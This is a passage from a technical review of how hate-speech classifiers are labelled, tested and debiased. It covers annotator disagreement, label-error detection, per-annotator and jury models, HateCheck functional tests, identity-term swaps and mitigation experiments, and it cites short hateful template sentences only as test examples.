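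Careless reading is therefore unlikely to explain most of these disputes. The workers relied on much the same words but disagreed about where offence becomes hate. Some may still have misunderstood a word they highlighted, such as a reclaimed slur. In a prescriptive project, the adjudicator should correct that misunderstanding, but a dispute about where offence becomes hate calls for a clearer guideline, so that similar posts get the same label in future.

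Documentation should include the annotation guidelines, how the team chose and trained annotators, and every individual label. Röttger and colleagues argue that published guidelines let outsiders see the standard and challenge it. Keeping individual labels takes little effort, and nobody can reconstruct them from a majority vote.

The argument for relabelling after a policy change is based on logic rather than experiments. Suppose a platform stops banning a certain kind of insult. Posts that annotators labelled hateful only because of that insult now have the wrong label, and anyone who applies the new rule correctly will be marked wrong on old test items. If annotators recorded which rule each post broke, the team can find the affected posts quickly. A stricter rule creates more work, because the team has to search the posts labelled "permitted" for those that are now forbidden. New training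 can also change reviewers' decisions, as it did in Meta's published figures. Operators who use policy prompts have to relabel their test posts too.

### Software that looks for wrong labels

Rechecking every label by hand is expensive, so engineers use models to pick out suspicious ones. *Confident Learning* (2019) presents a method that estimates how often annotators confuse each pair of classes. Engineers train a model on part of the dataset and score the rest, repeating this until every post has a score from a model that did not train on it. They then average each class's scores over the posts labeled with that class. A post is suspicious if its score for a different class is above that class's average. For example, if posts labeled "hateful" have an average hate score of 0.70, a post labeled "permitted" with a hate score of 0.90 is probably mislabeled. The method found many label problems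 in well-known image and text datasets.

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) instead follows a model during training. After each pass through the data, called an epoch, engineers record the probability the model gives to each post's existing label. They then map each post by the mean of these probabilities, called confidence, and their standard deviation, called variability.

| Probability of the existing label over five epochs | Confidence | Variability | Region of the map |
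|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.22 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

The figures in the table are invented. In the four real datasets the paper maps, hard-to-learn examples were often mislabeled, while ambiguous ones helped models perform well. The maps originally covered training data, but *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that engineers can also map a test set by scoring it after every epoch.

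Both methods flag labels that conflict with the model's predictions, which the model learned mostly from majority opinion. For example, most annotators might label a reclaimed slur hateful, while one post containing it goes to three people who know the friendly use and label it permitted. The model would give that post a high hate score, and the software would report a probable error. Changing the label would replace a correct label with a wrong one. The software would miss the mislabelled posts because their labels match the model's predictions.

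Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends on a post's correct class and not on its other features. Dialect bias violates this assumption, since permitted posts in AAE are more likely than other permitted posts to get the wrong label. Outside hate speech, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors confident learning identified in a set of small photographs did not match well with those that people recognised.

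In HateXplain, a model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 71% when it misclassified posts whose label was disputed between "hate speech" and "offensive". Software that treats a model's confident disagreement as evidence against a label could therefore report many such disputes as mistakes. It is safer to send flagged posts to people who know the dialect or community, without showing them the model's answer. The team should also check how many flagged labels come from each dialect and each group of annotators, and review a random sample of posts that the software did not flag.

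### One output per annotator

Engineers can also keep the disagreement and train a model to reproduce it. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a competition in this field, distinguishes between predicting the share of annotators who would choose each label (a soft label) and predicting each annotator's choice.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, took the individual approach. Their model has a shared part that processes the post and a small separate output for each annotator. Each output learns only from the posts its annotator labelled, while the shared part learns from all of them. For a new post, the model predicts every annotator's label and takes a majority vote.

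Davani and colleagues tested the new model on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by about three of 18 annotators. Its F1 score for predicting the majority label was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary model. Precision rose from 50% to 59%, but the share of hateful posts caught fell from 69% to 60%. For every 100 hateful posts, the new model missed about 9 more and wrongly flagged about 28 fewer permitted posts. Raising the ordinary model's threshold for flagging posts might have produced a similar trade-off, so the F1 score alone does not establish much of an advantage.

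The separate outputs also showed when the model was likely to be wrong. Their variance can range from 0, when all outputs agree, to 0.25, when they split evenly. It averaged 0.05 for correct predictions and 0.17 for incorrect ones, so a platform could send high-variance posts to human reviewers. Training took only slightly longer, at 22.3 minutes instead of 20.5. Training a separate model for each annotator took 158 minutes and gave worse results.

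The larger drawback is how much data the method needs, because each output requires enough examples. On a second dataset, which covered six emotions, the method did worse than an ordinary model on four. After Davani and colleagues excluded annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer, it did better on four of the six, although the differences were small.

Tests from 2026 are less encouraging. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three BERT models on HateXplain. One used majority labels, one used soft labels, and one had a separate output for each of 106 annotators who had labeled at least 50 training posts.

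| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on posts where annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hate-or-offensive disputes | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

The model with separate outputs did worst on disputed posts but was much less overconfident. Its accuracy was low partly because the test used the majority label as the correct answer, so predictions that matched the minority label counted as errors. The model also averaged its 106 outputs, which could erase a minority view it had learned.

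In the Arabic sexism data, neither separate outputs nor soft labels clearly changed how well models predicted the majority label. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' split on disputed comments, but further from it on unanimous ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested whether the models could predict which comments people would dispute. The best AUC was 0.67, compared with about 0.60 for a simple model based on word frequencies. Uncertainty is therefore a weak basis for choosing which posts to send to reviewers, at least in this dataset.

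In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) compared 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found that they were less accurate for annotators who often disagreed with others. This is a more basic problem, because these are the people the methods should help to represent. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by about 2.5% of its maximum possible value. The number of posts an annotator had labelled made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the emotion results of Davani and colleagues, but some annotators in that study had labelled almost no positive examples, and many of the 15 algorithms work differently from the one used there. The comparison is also correlational, so it does not show what would happen if the same person labelled more posts.

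Grouping annotators may reduce the need for data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes models that predict the labels of clusters of annotators who tend to agree. These models did better than both majority voting and separate models for individuals, and needed less computing. However, clustering risks obscuring the views of an annotator who differs from the group on only a few important posts.

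Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that general language models can predict an annotator's labels from examples of that person's earlier answers. Bazaid and Zubiaga tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, using eight examples per annotator. Compared with asking the model only whether a comment was sexist, adding the examples reduced errors for Saudi and Egyptian annotators but raised them for Moroccans from 20.6% to 23.7%.

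### Choosing a jury

A model with separate outputs still needs a rule for combining them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator decide whose predicted opinions count. The operator specifies the makeup of a jury, usually of 12 people, by characteristics such as gender, race or politics. The system draws annotators with those characteristics from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the post and averages the predicted ratings. It repeats this process 100 times and reports the median result.

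The jury's composition can decide the outcome. Suppose the system predicts that Black jurors would give a post with a reclaimed slur an average toxicity of 0.4 out of 4 and other jurors would give it 1.8, and the platform acts on posts that score 1 or more. With three Black jurors out of 12, the average is 1.45 and the platform acts. With seven, it is 0.98 and the post stays up. The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision, and operators can vary the jury by subject, for example by adding women when a post is about women.

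Gordon and colleagues trained the system on the toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues' survey. On average, its predictions differed from an individual's rating by 0.61 points on the five-level scale, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the annotators' demographic groups had an average error of 0.81, so much of the improvement came from modeling individual annotators.

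In a separate test, 16 content moderators designed juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the original dataset. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary model's decisions, more often for comments on which annotators disagreed. The choice of jury therefore affects which comments are removed, but the test could not establish whether the new decisions were better because it had no independent standard for removal.

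Jury learning requires personal information that annotators may not want to disclose, such as their sexual orientation, and Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might recover it. It also needs enough annotators with each combination of characteristics. HateXplain doesn't include this information about its annotators, which is one reason Muhumuza and colleagues could not test the method on that dataset. Results from Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that jurors with unusual opinions may be the hardest to predict. The method also doesn't prevent misuse, because an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier.

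### Separating strict annotators from hateful posts

To build the Measuring Hate Speech scale, Kennedy and colleagues measured the differences between annotators and subtracted them. They used item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that can separate the difficulty of an exam question from the ability of the student. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was disrespectful, dehumanised people or called for violence. The scale runs from supportive speech through neutral comments and insults to calls for genocide.

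For each pair of neighbouring answers, the model estimates the odds that an annotator chooses the more hateful one:

log odds = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the annotator − difficulty of that step on the answer scale

The term "severity" can be misleading here, because an annotator with high severity requires strong evidence before giving a hateful rating and so calls fewer comments hateful. Suppose a comment's hatefulness is 1.0, the question's difficulty is 0.5 and the step's difficulty is 0. An annotator with a severity of −0.5 has a 73% chance of choosing the more hateful answer, while one with a severity of 1.5 has a 27% chance. These two will often disagree, but if each is consistent, their answers can support the same estimate of the comment's hatefulness.

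The calculation works only if annotators rate some of the same comments. Kennedy and colleagues had 11,143 people label 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, with four annotators for most comments. Each person rated 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set, which linked all the annotators in one network. Without those links, the model could not distinguish a strict annotator from one who happened to receive milder comments.

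The hatefulness scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels. A classifier that predicted the answers to the ten questions and converted them into a score reached a correlation of 0.843 with the scale, compared with 0.839 for one that predicted the score directly. Predicting the ten answers therefore mainly makes the score easier to explain. The labelling is slow and expensive. Annotators took a median of 49 minutes to label 26 comments, whereas a yes-or-no label takes a few seconds. They received $7 for the 26 comments, so four ratings of an ordinary comment cost about $1.40.

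The basic model also gives each annotator a single severity, whatever group a comment is about, so it would misrepresent someone who is lenient towards anti-Black posts but strict about swearing. It also could not detect a bias shared by all annotators, because that bias would be counted as part of the comment's hatefulness.

Sachdeva and Boudol extended the model to detect differences between target groups, and used the human scale to test nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. All nine rated comments as hateful more readily than the median human. In 82 of 126 combinations of language model and target group, the ratings differed significantly from what the language model's overall severity would predict. For example, all nine rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as hateful less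 readily.

Sachdeva and Boudol also found that reversing the order of the questions made the four least capable models significantly less likely to choose more hateful answers. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds fell by nearly half. An ordinary accuracy figure would not have shown most of this, but getting such detail requires a carefully designed set of questions and a large human study, an overhead that Sachdeva and Boudol acknowledge is substantial.

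### Who decides when a platform must give one answer

All these methods can describe disagreement, but a platform must either leave a post up or act on it. The outcome depends on who recruited the annotators in majority voting, who picked the jury in jury learning, and who set the threshold on a continuous scale. Gordon and colleagues worry that platforms could use a simulated jury to avoid blame for their decisions. They argue that the organisation using the classifier remains responsible, and recommend that it publish the jury's composition.

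Prescriptive labels are usually better for enforcement, because users can read a rule and argue against it, which they can hardly do with an average of strangers' opinions. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends prescriptive guidelines for content moderation. Descriptive ratings are more useful earlier, when the platform is writing the rule and needs to know whom it would affect. Röttger and colleagues warn that the rule may leave out minority views if marginalised people don't help write it.

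Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from the communities that hateful posts target. They call for voluntary participation, fair pay, clear warnings and mental health support, because annotation repeatedly exposes these people to abuse of their own group. It is also unclear who can speak for a whole community.

One Egyptian comment in the Arabic data told a woman that wearing the hijab was a religious duty and not her choice. All three Egyptian annotators labelled it not sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled it sexist, even though its prompt contained the same definition the annotators used. If a global platform's policy does not cover such comments, the decision will depend on which annotators or model the platform uses.

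## Tests with constructed sentences: templates, functional tests and identity swaps

Researchers can avoid many disputes over labels by writing their own test sentences, with correct labels that few people would question. They can then change one word at a time to see which changes affect the classifier's score.

### Identity-term templates

Early toxicity classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave very high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training data, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the comments were toxic, so more than half of those containing "gay" must have been toxic, and the models learned to associate the word itself with toxicity.

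To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues inserted 51 identity terms into harmless templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and toxic ones, such as "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appeared in the same sentences, so the rest of the wording could not explain a difference in results between terms.

Overall accuracy gave little sign of trouble. The original model had an AUC of 0.960 on ordinary Wikipedia comments and 0.952 on the templates. Dixon and colleagues therefore also calculated the equality difference for false positives:

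false positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |overall false positive rate − false positive rate for the term|

The original model's total was 74.1. The total for a single model cannot exceed 51, the number of terms, so this figure presumably covers all ten copies of the model that the team trained. The average gap would then be about 15 percentage points per term. The team reduced the gap by adding harmless training text that contained the affected terms.

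The templates test for toxicity, not hate speech. For example, in one of the toxic templates, the speaker mentions their own identity and then insults the reader, without attacking any group.

### Changing only the group

A counterfactual swap compares two versions of a sentence that differ only in the group they name. Suppose a classifier gives these invented scores:

| Sentence | Buddhists | Muslims | Change |
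|---|---|---|---|
| "I live with two …" | 0.10 | 0.55 | +0.45 |
| "I hate …" | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a platform would remove the harmless sentence about Muslims and keep the one about Buddhists. At 0.8, it would remove the hateful sentence about Muslims but not the one about Buddhists. At 0.6, it would make no errors, so a change in score does not always change a decision. Swaps require only the classifier's output, so auditors can also use them on commercial services.

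A swap is valid only if both versions have the same correct label. "I hate Muslims" and "I hate Nazis" fail this condition under most definitions of hate speech, because Nazis are not a protected group. If the tester compares scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the two versions should also be about equally severe. Saying that a group belongs in a zoo dehumanises any group, but it repeats an old racist insult when the group is Black people, so a somewhat higher score for that version could be reasonable. Some sentences have no counterpart, such as a friendly use of a reclaimed slur when the other group has no such word.

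### The EU agency's tests in three languages

*Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), extended the template method to German and Italian. Most commercial classifiers were not open to this kind of testing, so the researchers built three of their own for each language. The simplest looked only at which words occurred in a post. Another used word embeddings, numerical representations of words learned from other text, and the most advanced adapted a pre-trained language model.

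The English test had more than 7,300 sentences. The German and Italian tests were about twice as large because they included masculine and feminine forms. On average, the English classifiers wrongly flagged 60% of harmless sentences with terms for Muslims, 51% of those with terms for gay people and 38% of those with terms for Jews.

The same classifiers missed only about 11–20% of the offensive sentences about these three groups, compared with about half for most other groups. A classifier that reacts strongly to the word "Muslim" restricts harmless speech about Muslims but also catches more abuse of them. Either error rate alone would therefore give a misleading picture of which groups are worse off.

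The bias was strongest in the simplest classifier, which learned only from the labelled tweets. But for "Jew", the false positive rate was higher in the classifier with word embeddings, so some of the bias came from the embeddings. The German classifiers flagged harmless sentences more often on average than the English ones, and FRA also reports gender bias in German and Italian. The training data differed in source and purpose as well as language, so these tests cannot show how much of the difference comes from the languages themselves.

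### HateCheck

Templates such as "I am [term]" test little besides how a classifier reacts to a group's name. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) covers a wider range of language with functional tests, an idea from software engineering. Each test checks whether a classifier can handle one kind of sentence. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives a simple example, in which a classifier should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza".

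Röttger and colleagues chose the functions by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems removed counter-speech, so the suite tests for this error. The team kept 29 of 59 candidate functions, choosing those it could test with short English texts and clear answers. It left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

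Eighteen functions cover kinds of hate, and eleven cover harmless sentences that resemble it. The team wrote 3,901 sentences, most of them from templates filled with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labelled each sentence, and at least four agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. The team deleted the other 22 sentences. To avoid under-representing any group, it also deleted all other sentences from the same templates, which left 3,728.

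The team tested two BERT models, one trained on the 2017 dataset and one on the Founta dataset. They also tested two commercial services, Perspective (using its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5) and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of sentences each classified correctly.

| Kind of sentence | Correct label | BERT, 2017 dataset | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
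|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit dislike of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Implicit hate | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Hate with a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Hate with extra spaces between letters | Hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Permitted | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | Permitted | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
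| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Permitted | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Neutral statements about a group | Permitted | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |

Perspective caught almost all explicit hate but also flagged nearly every sentence that negated it. SiftNinja scored well on harmless sentences because it flagged very little, and it missed 91% of all hateful sentences. Results for a harmless function can therefore be interpreted only alongside results for the matching kind of hate.

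The two BERT models had the same design, so differences in their results probably come from the training data. On 19 friendly sentences with the n-word ending in "a", the model trained on the 2017 dataset classified 89.5% correctly and the Founta model classified none correctly. On sentences that differed only in the group named, the 2017 model classified 34.9% correctly for women and between 69% and 74% for every other group. The Founta model did worst for disabled people, at 37.1%. Perspective scored about 80% for all seven groups, even though it wrongly flagged most counter-speech as hateful.

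### Other languages and generated tests

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to ten more languages, with 36,582 sentences. Native speakers adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally and chose groups relevant to each language, such as lower-caste people in Hindi. The new tests omit reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalents, so they do not cover one of the most difficult problems in English.

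The team used the suite to test a multilingual model that it had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in four of the suite's languages.

| Kind of sentence | Arabic | Hindi | Italian | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with a slur | 76.9 | 64.4 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Negated hate | 17.9 | 10.0 | 33.6 | 35.0 |
| Positive statements about a group | 47.6 | 40.0 | 81.4 | 73.8 |
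| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 10.3 | 17.1 | 37.9 | 61.4 |

The model flagged too much in Arabic and Hindi and missed more slurs in Italian and Polish. With a single threshold, it would therefore mostly over-block in some languages and under-block more in others. Target bias also varied. In French, F1 was 56.4 for sentences about gay people and 70.9 for the same sentences about women. Comparisons between languages are approximate because the sentences are not exact translations.

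Writing so many sentences by hand is slow. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) describes a suite in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote the sentences and a second model checked them. The suite covers the same functions except spelling variations. Generated sentences can be more varied than those built from templates, but their labels are only as reliable as the checking model, which may share the weaknesses of the systems under test.

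### Results for current language models

Current language models do much better on HateCheck. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models from Chinese developers in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. Even MiniMax, which had trouble with counter-speech, classified 84.4% of the quoted examples correctly, compared with 15.6% for Perspective in 2020.

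Wang and Song then looked for unequal treatment of groups in 421 templates that work for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful. They excluded another 132, mainly because the sentences contained slurs that apply only to some groups. For each hateful template, they calculated an excess error for women:

excess error = error on the version about women − average error on the six other versions

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model misses only the version about women, the excess error is 1. If it also misses the version about immigrants, the excess error is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

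Averaged over the hateful templates, the excess was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek, or about 27 and 14 extra missed sentences out of 325. It was 1.6 points for GLM, while MiniMax missed only two of the sentences about women. Hy4 also missed more hate against immigrants, by 2.9 points. Some current models therefore still have the bias against women that appeared in the BERT models, but it is not inevitable.

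One of the templates is "I really can't stand [group] like you." Hy4 flagged the version about trans people and described it as "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group". It did not flag the version about women, which it described as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". Either interpretation is defensible, but using a different one for each group is hard to justify. The same contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Wang and Song compared for Hy4. A model's explanations may not reflect how it reached its answers, so they are weaker evidence than the answers themselves.

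A clearer policy prompt did not close the gaps. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gaps for women fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. The definition did not mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Operators who add a list of protected groups to a prompt should therefore test groups missing from the list as well as those on it.

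Most of the apparent bias in false positives came from reclaimed slurs. GLM wrongly flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people (10.4%), compared with at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 contained reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for certain groups. On templates that were identical across groups, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. The remedy is therefore to handle reclaimed slurs better, rather than to correct a general reaction to mentions of Black people. The errors still do harm, since Black users who write such sentences would lose their posts.

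Changing other words can reveal different shortcuts. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) added swear words to harmless HateCheck sentences that had none. Accuracy fell sharply for Perspective and for versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, and the larger models tended to lose more. It changed less for Llama Guard 3, a model specialised for moderation. Masking swear words in hateful sentences also reduced accuracy, but this result is harder to interpret because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, removing the word sometimes removes the hate too, making "not hateful" the right answer.

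### One sentence, seven systems

Two platforms with similar rules may treat the same post differently because they use different classifiers. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) studied this in *Model-Dependent Moderation* with a factorial design, which combines every option for one part of a sentence with every option for the other parts.

Each sentence began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase such as "are a plague on society". It could then end there or continue with one of 70 additions: 25 weak incitements, 25 strong ones and 20 specific calls to action. The total was

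2 quantifiers × 125 groups × 54 phrases × 71 endings = 958,500 sentences

The paper reports 55 phrases, but only 54 fits its total. Fasching and Lelkes also created about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences to test for false positives.

They gave the sentences to seven systems. They used a short prompt to ask the four general language models for a rating from 1 to 10 and a yes-or-no decision, without defining hate speech. The table shows the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for hateful sentences about "woke people".

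| System | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Moderation Endpoint | Moderation service | 0.943 |
| Mistral Large 24.11 | General language model | 0.739 |
| DeepSeek V3 | General language model | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General language model | 0.538 |
| Perspective | Scoring service | 0.508 |
| GPT-4o | General language model | 0.464 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation-latest | Moderation service | 0.417 |

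Scores for the same sentences about Christians ranged from 0.588 to 0.970, and those about Asians from 0.627 to 0.999. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2. The scores were closest for some of the worst slurs, to which almost every system gave high scores. Scores varied most for groups defined by education or by an interest, such as animal rights activists, followed by groups defined by class. They varied least for groups defined by sexual orientation, gender or race.

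The missing definition could explain much of that pattern. Many policies do not protect college students or animal rights activists as groups, so a low score for an insult to them may be correct. The differences for Christians and Asians are harder to explain this way, since religion and race are protected characteristics under almost any definition.

Raw scores also exaggerate or hide differences in decisions. Fasching and Lelkes estimated that OpenAI's service flags content above about 0.40 and Mistral's above about 0.63, so a score of 0.5 leads to a flag from OpenAI's service but not from Mistral's. The general language models had no fixed cutoff. Mistral Large, for example, tended to flag sentences about Christians at about 0.4 but sentences with anti-Black slurs only above 0.6, but its results are less reliable because it often refused to rate sentences with slurs.

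For positive sentences without slurs, average scores were below 0.02 in most systems, but around 0.1 for Perspective and Mistral's moderation service. The systems differed most on sentences about extremists and sentences with slurs. Positive sentences about "alt-right members" averaged 0.957 with Mistral's service and 0 with GPT-4o. For positive sentences with anti-Black slurs, averages ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 with Claude and from 0.018 to 0.142 with OpenAI's service.

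These sentences have no obvious correct label. "All KKK members are great people" is positive in tone but praises a racist organisation. "All [slur] are great people" might be mockery or a friendly use of a reclaimed word. Some combinations of hateful phrases and groups also break the rule for valid swaps. "All Christians are diseased" is an insult, but the same phrase about "HIV positive individuals", another of the 125 groups, could be a crude description of a medical fact. The study is strong evidence that systems disagree, but it does not show which system is right. Fasching and Lelkes plan to compare the results with human judgements, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

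The general language models in the study date from 2024, and no one appears to have published results from testing newer models on the same sentences. Wang and Song's test is the closest recent equivalent, but it covers different models and only seven groups. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to choosing a system today, although the method would still work.

### What a passed test leaves open

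Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on a HateCheck function shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. A model might pass the negation test because it has learned to ignore hateful words after "no", but still wrongly flag "I never said Muslims deserve to die". A failed test is more informative, since a classifier that flags "No Muslim deserves to die" clearly has a problem.

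Constructed sentences are also unlike most real posts. Those in HateCheck average under nine words and have no thread, image or author. They include little community slang, and none combines two identities, although one interviewee described receiving abuse aimed at her as a Black woman. More than two-thirds of the sentences are hateful, so accuracy on HateCheck is almost useless for estimating precision on a platform, where hate is rare. The real comments that Borkan and colleagues labelled for identity are closer to actual use, but comments about different groups differ in more than the group's name, so a careful evaluation needs both kinds of test.

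Public test sentences can also end up in a model's training data. HateCheck has been online for years, and a model trained on its sentences and labels may do better on them than on new sentences of the same kind. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) used HateCheck to test three language models but could rule out earlier exposure for only one, Flan-T5. Some of the improvement since 2020 may therefore come from training on the test sentences. Developers can avoid this by writing new sentences and keeping them private, but outsiders then cannot check whether the labels are right or the swaps valid.

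## Mitigation experiments: changing the training data and the training objective

Constructed sentences can show that a particular word causes a classifier to make errors. To reduce such a bias, developers can change the labelled posts used for training or the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Experiments then compare the changed classifier with an otherwise similar one. They should report both the false positive rate and the false negative rate, though several of those below report only one. A classifier can produce fewer false positives just by flagging fewer posts.

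The methods also differ in the information they need. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection*, by Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke, compares them partly by whether they require knowledge of a protected attribute. A list of words is usually enough to reduce bias against identity terms. Reducing dialect bias usually requires an estimate of each post's dialect. Most of the studies here used the Blodgett model for this, so their estimates include that model's errors.

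### Adding harmless examples

The toxicity classifier that Dixon and colleagues tested with templates overreacted to words such as "gay" because too many of the training comments with those words were toxic. The team added harmless text containing the affected words until the share of toxic comments among them matched the share in the whole dataset. If a word appears in t toxic and n harmless comments, and a share p of all comments is toxic, the number of harmless examples to add is

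t × (1 − p) / p − n

If a word appears in 60 toxic and 40 harmless comments, and 10% of all comments are toxic, the word needs 60 × 9 − 40 = 500 new harmless examples to match that rate. Dixon and colleagues balanced the data separately for each range of comment lengths. Toxic comments tend to be short, so if the new examples had all been long, the classifier could still have treated a short comment about gay people as toxic.

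The new text came from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed to be harmless. A check of 1,000 examples confirmed this for 99.5% of them. The team added 4,620 examples to 127,820 comments. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen extracts.

| | Original data | Random text added | Targeted text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
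| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

The targeted text reduced the gaps between identity terms by 29% for false positives and 16% for false negatives. The random text did not reduce them, so the improvement did not come from having more data.

An equality difference measures how unevenly errors are spread across groups, so the figure for false negatives would not have changed if the classifier had started to miss more toxic comments about every group equally. The nearly constant AUC makes a large loss of this kind unlikely.

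This remedy suits identity terms because an encyclopaedia has plenty of neutral sentences about gay people or Muslims. It has very few sentences written in AAE, so a developer correcting dialect bias this way would need harmless posts by AAE speakers.

### Hiding identity terms or limiting their influence

Developers can also prevent a classifier from seeing the words that mislead it. In *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (2020), Badjatiya and colleagues look for words that the classifier stereotypes and replace them with more general expressions. For example, "Muslims" and "Buddhists" might both become "religious group", so the classifier could not score them differently. The evaluation uses AUC and bias scores, which do not show how many hateful posts the classifier misses because of these replacements.

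A group's name is often part of what makes a post hateful. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) measured how much deleting such names worsens classification. (This is not the Kennedy team that built the Measuring Hate Speech scale.) They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, 2,027 of them hateful, and deleted 25 group names from both the training and the test posts. They compared deletion with a penalty that leaves the names in place but discourages the classifier from relying on them.

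The penalty depends on a word's importance, which is the average change in the hate score when the word disappears. To calculate it, an algorithm masks the word and compares the scores, while another language model repeatedly fills in different surrounding words. Averaging over these contexts isolates the effect of the word alone. Training then minimises

total loss = classification loss + α × sum of (importance)² over the group names in the post

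where α sets the strength of the penalty. If "Muslims" raises the score by 2 on average and α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4. If it raises the score by only 0.5, the penalty is 0.025. The classifier can still learn that "Muslims" next to a dehumanising phrase is hateful, because that effect comes from the combination.

For an outside test, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the group names. They assumed that none were hateful except in quotations, so they counted every flag as a false positive. The third column below is approximate, calculated from the average precision and recall they reported for the Gab test set.

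| Classifier | Hateful Gab posts missed | Permitted Gab posts wrongly flagged | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BERT | 33% | 9% | 22% |
| Group names deleted | 40% | 9% | 10% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 31% | 9% | 17% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 31% | 12% | 10% |

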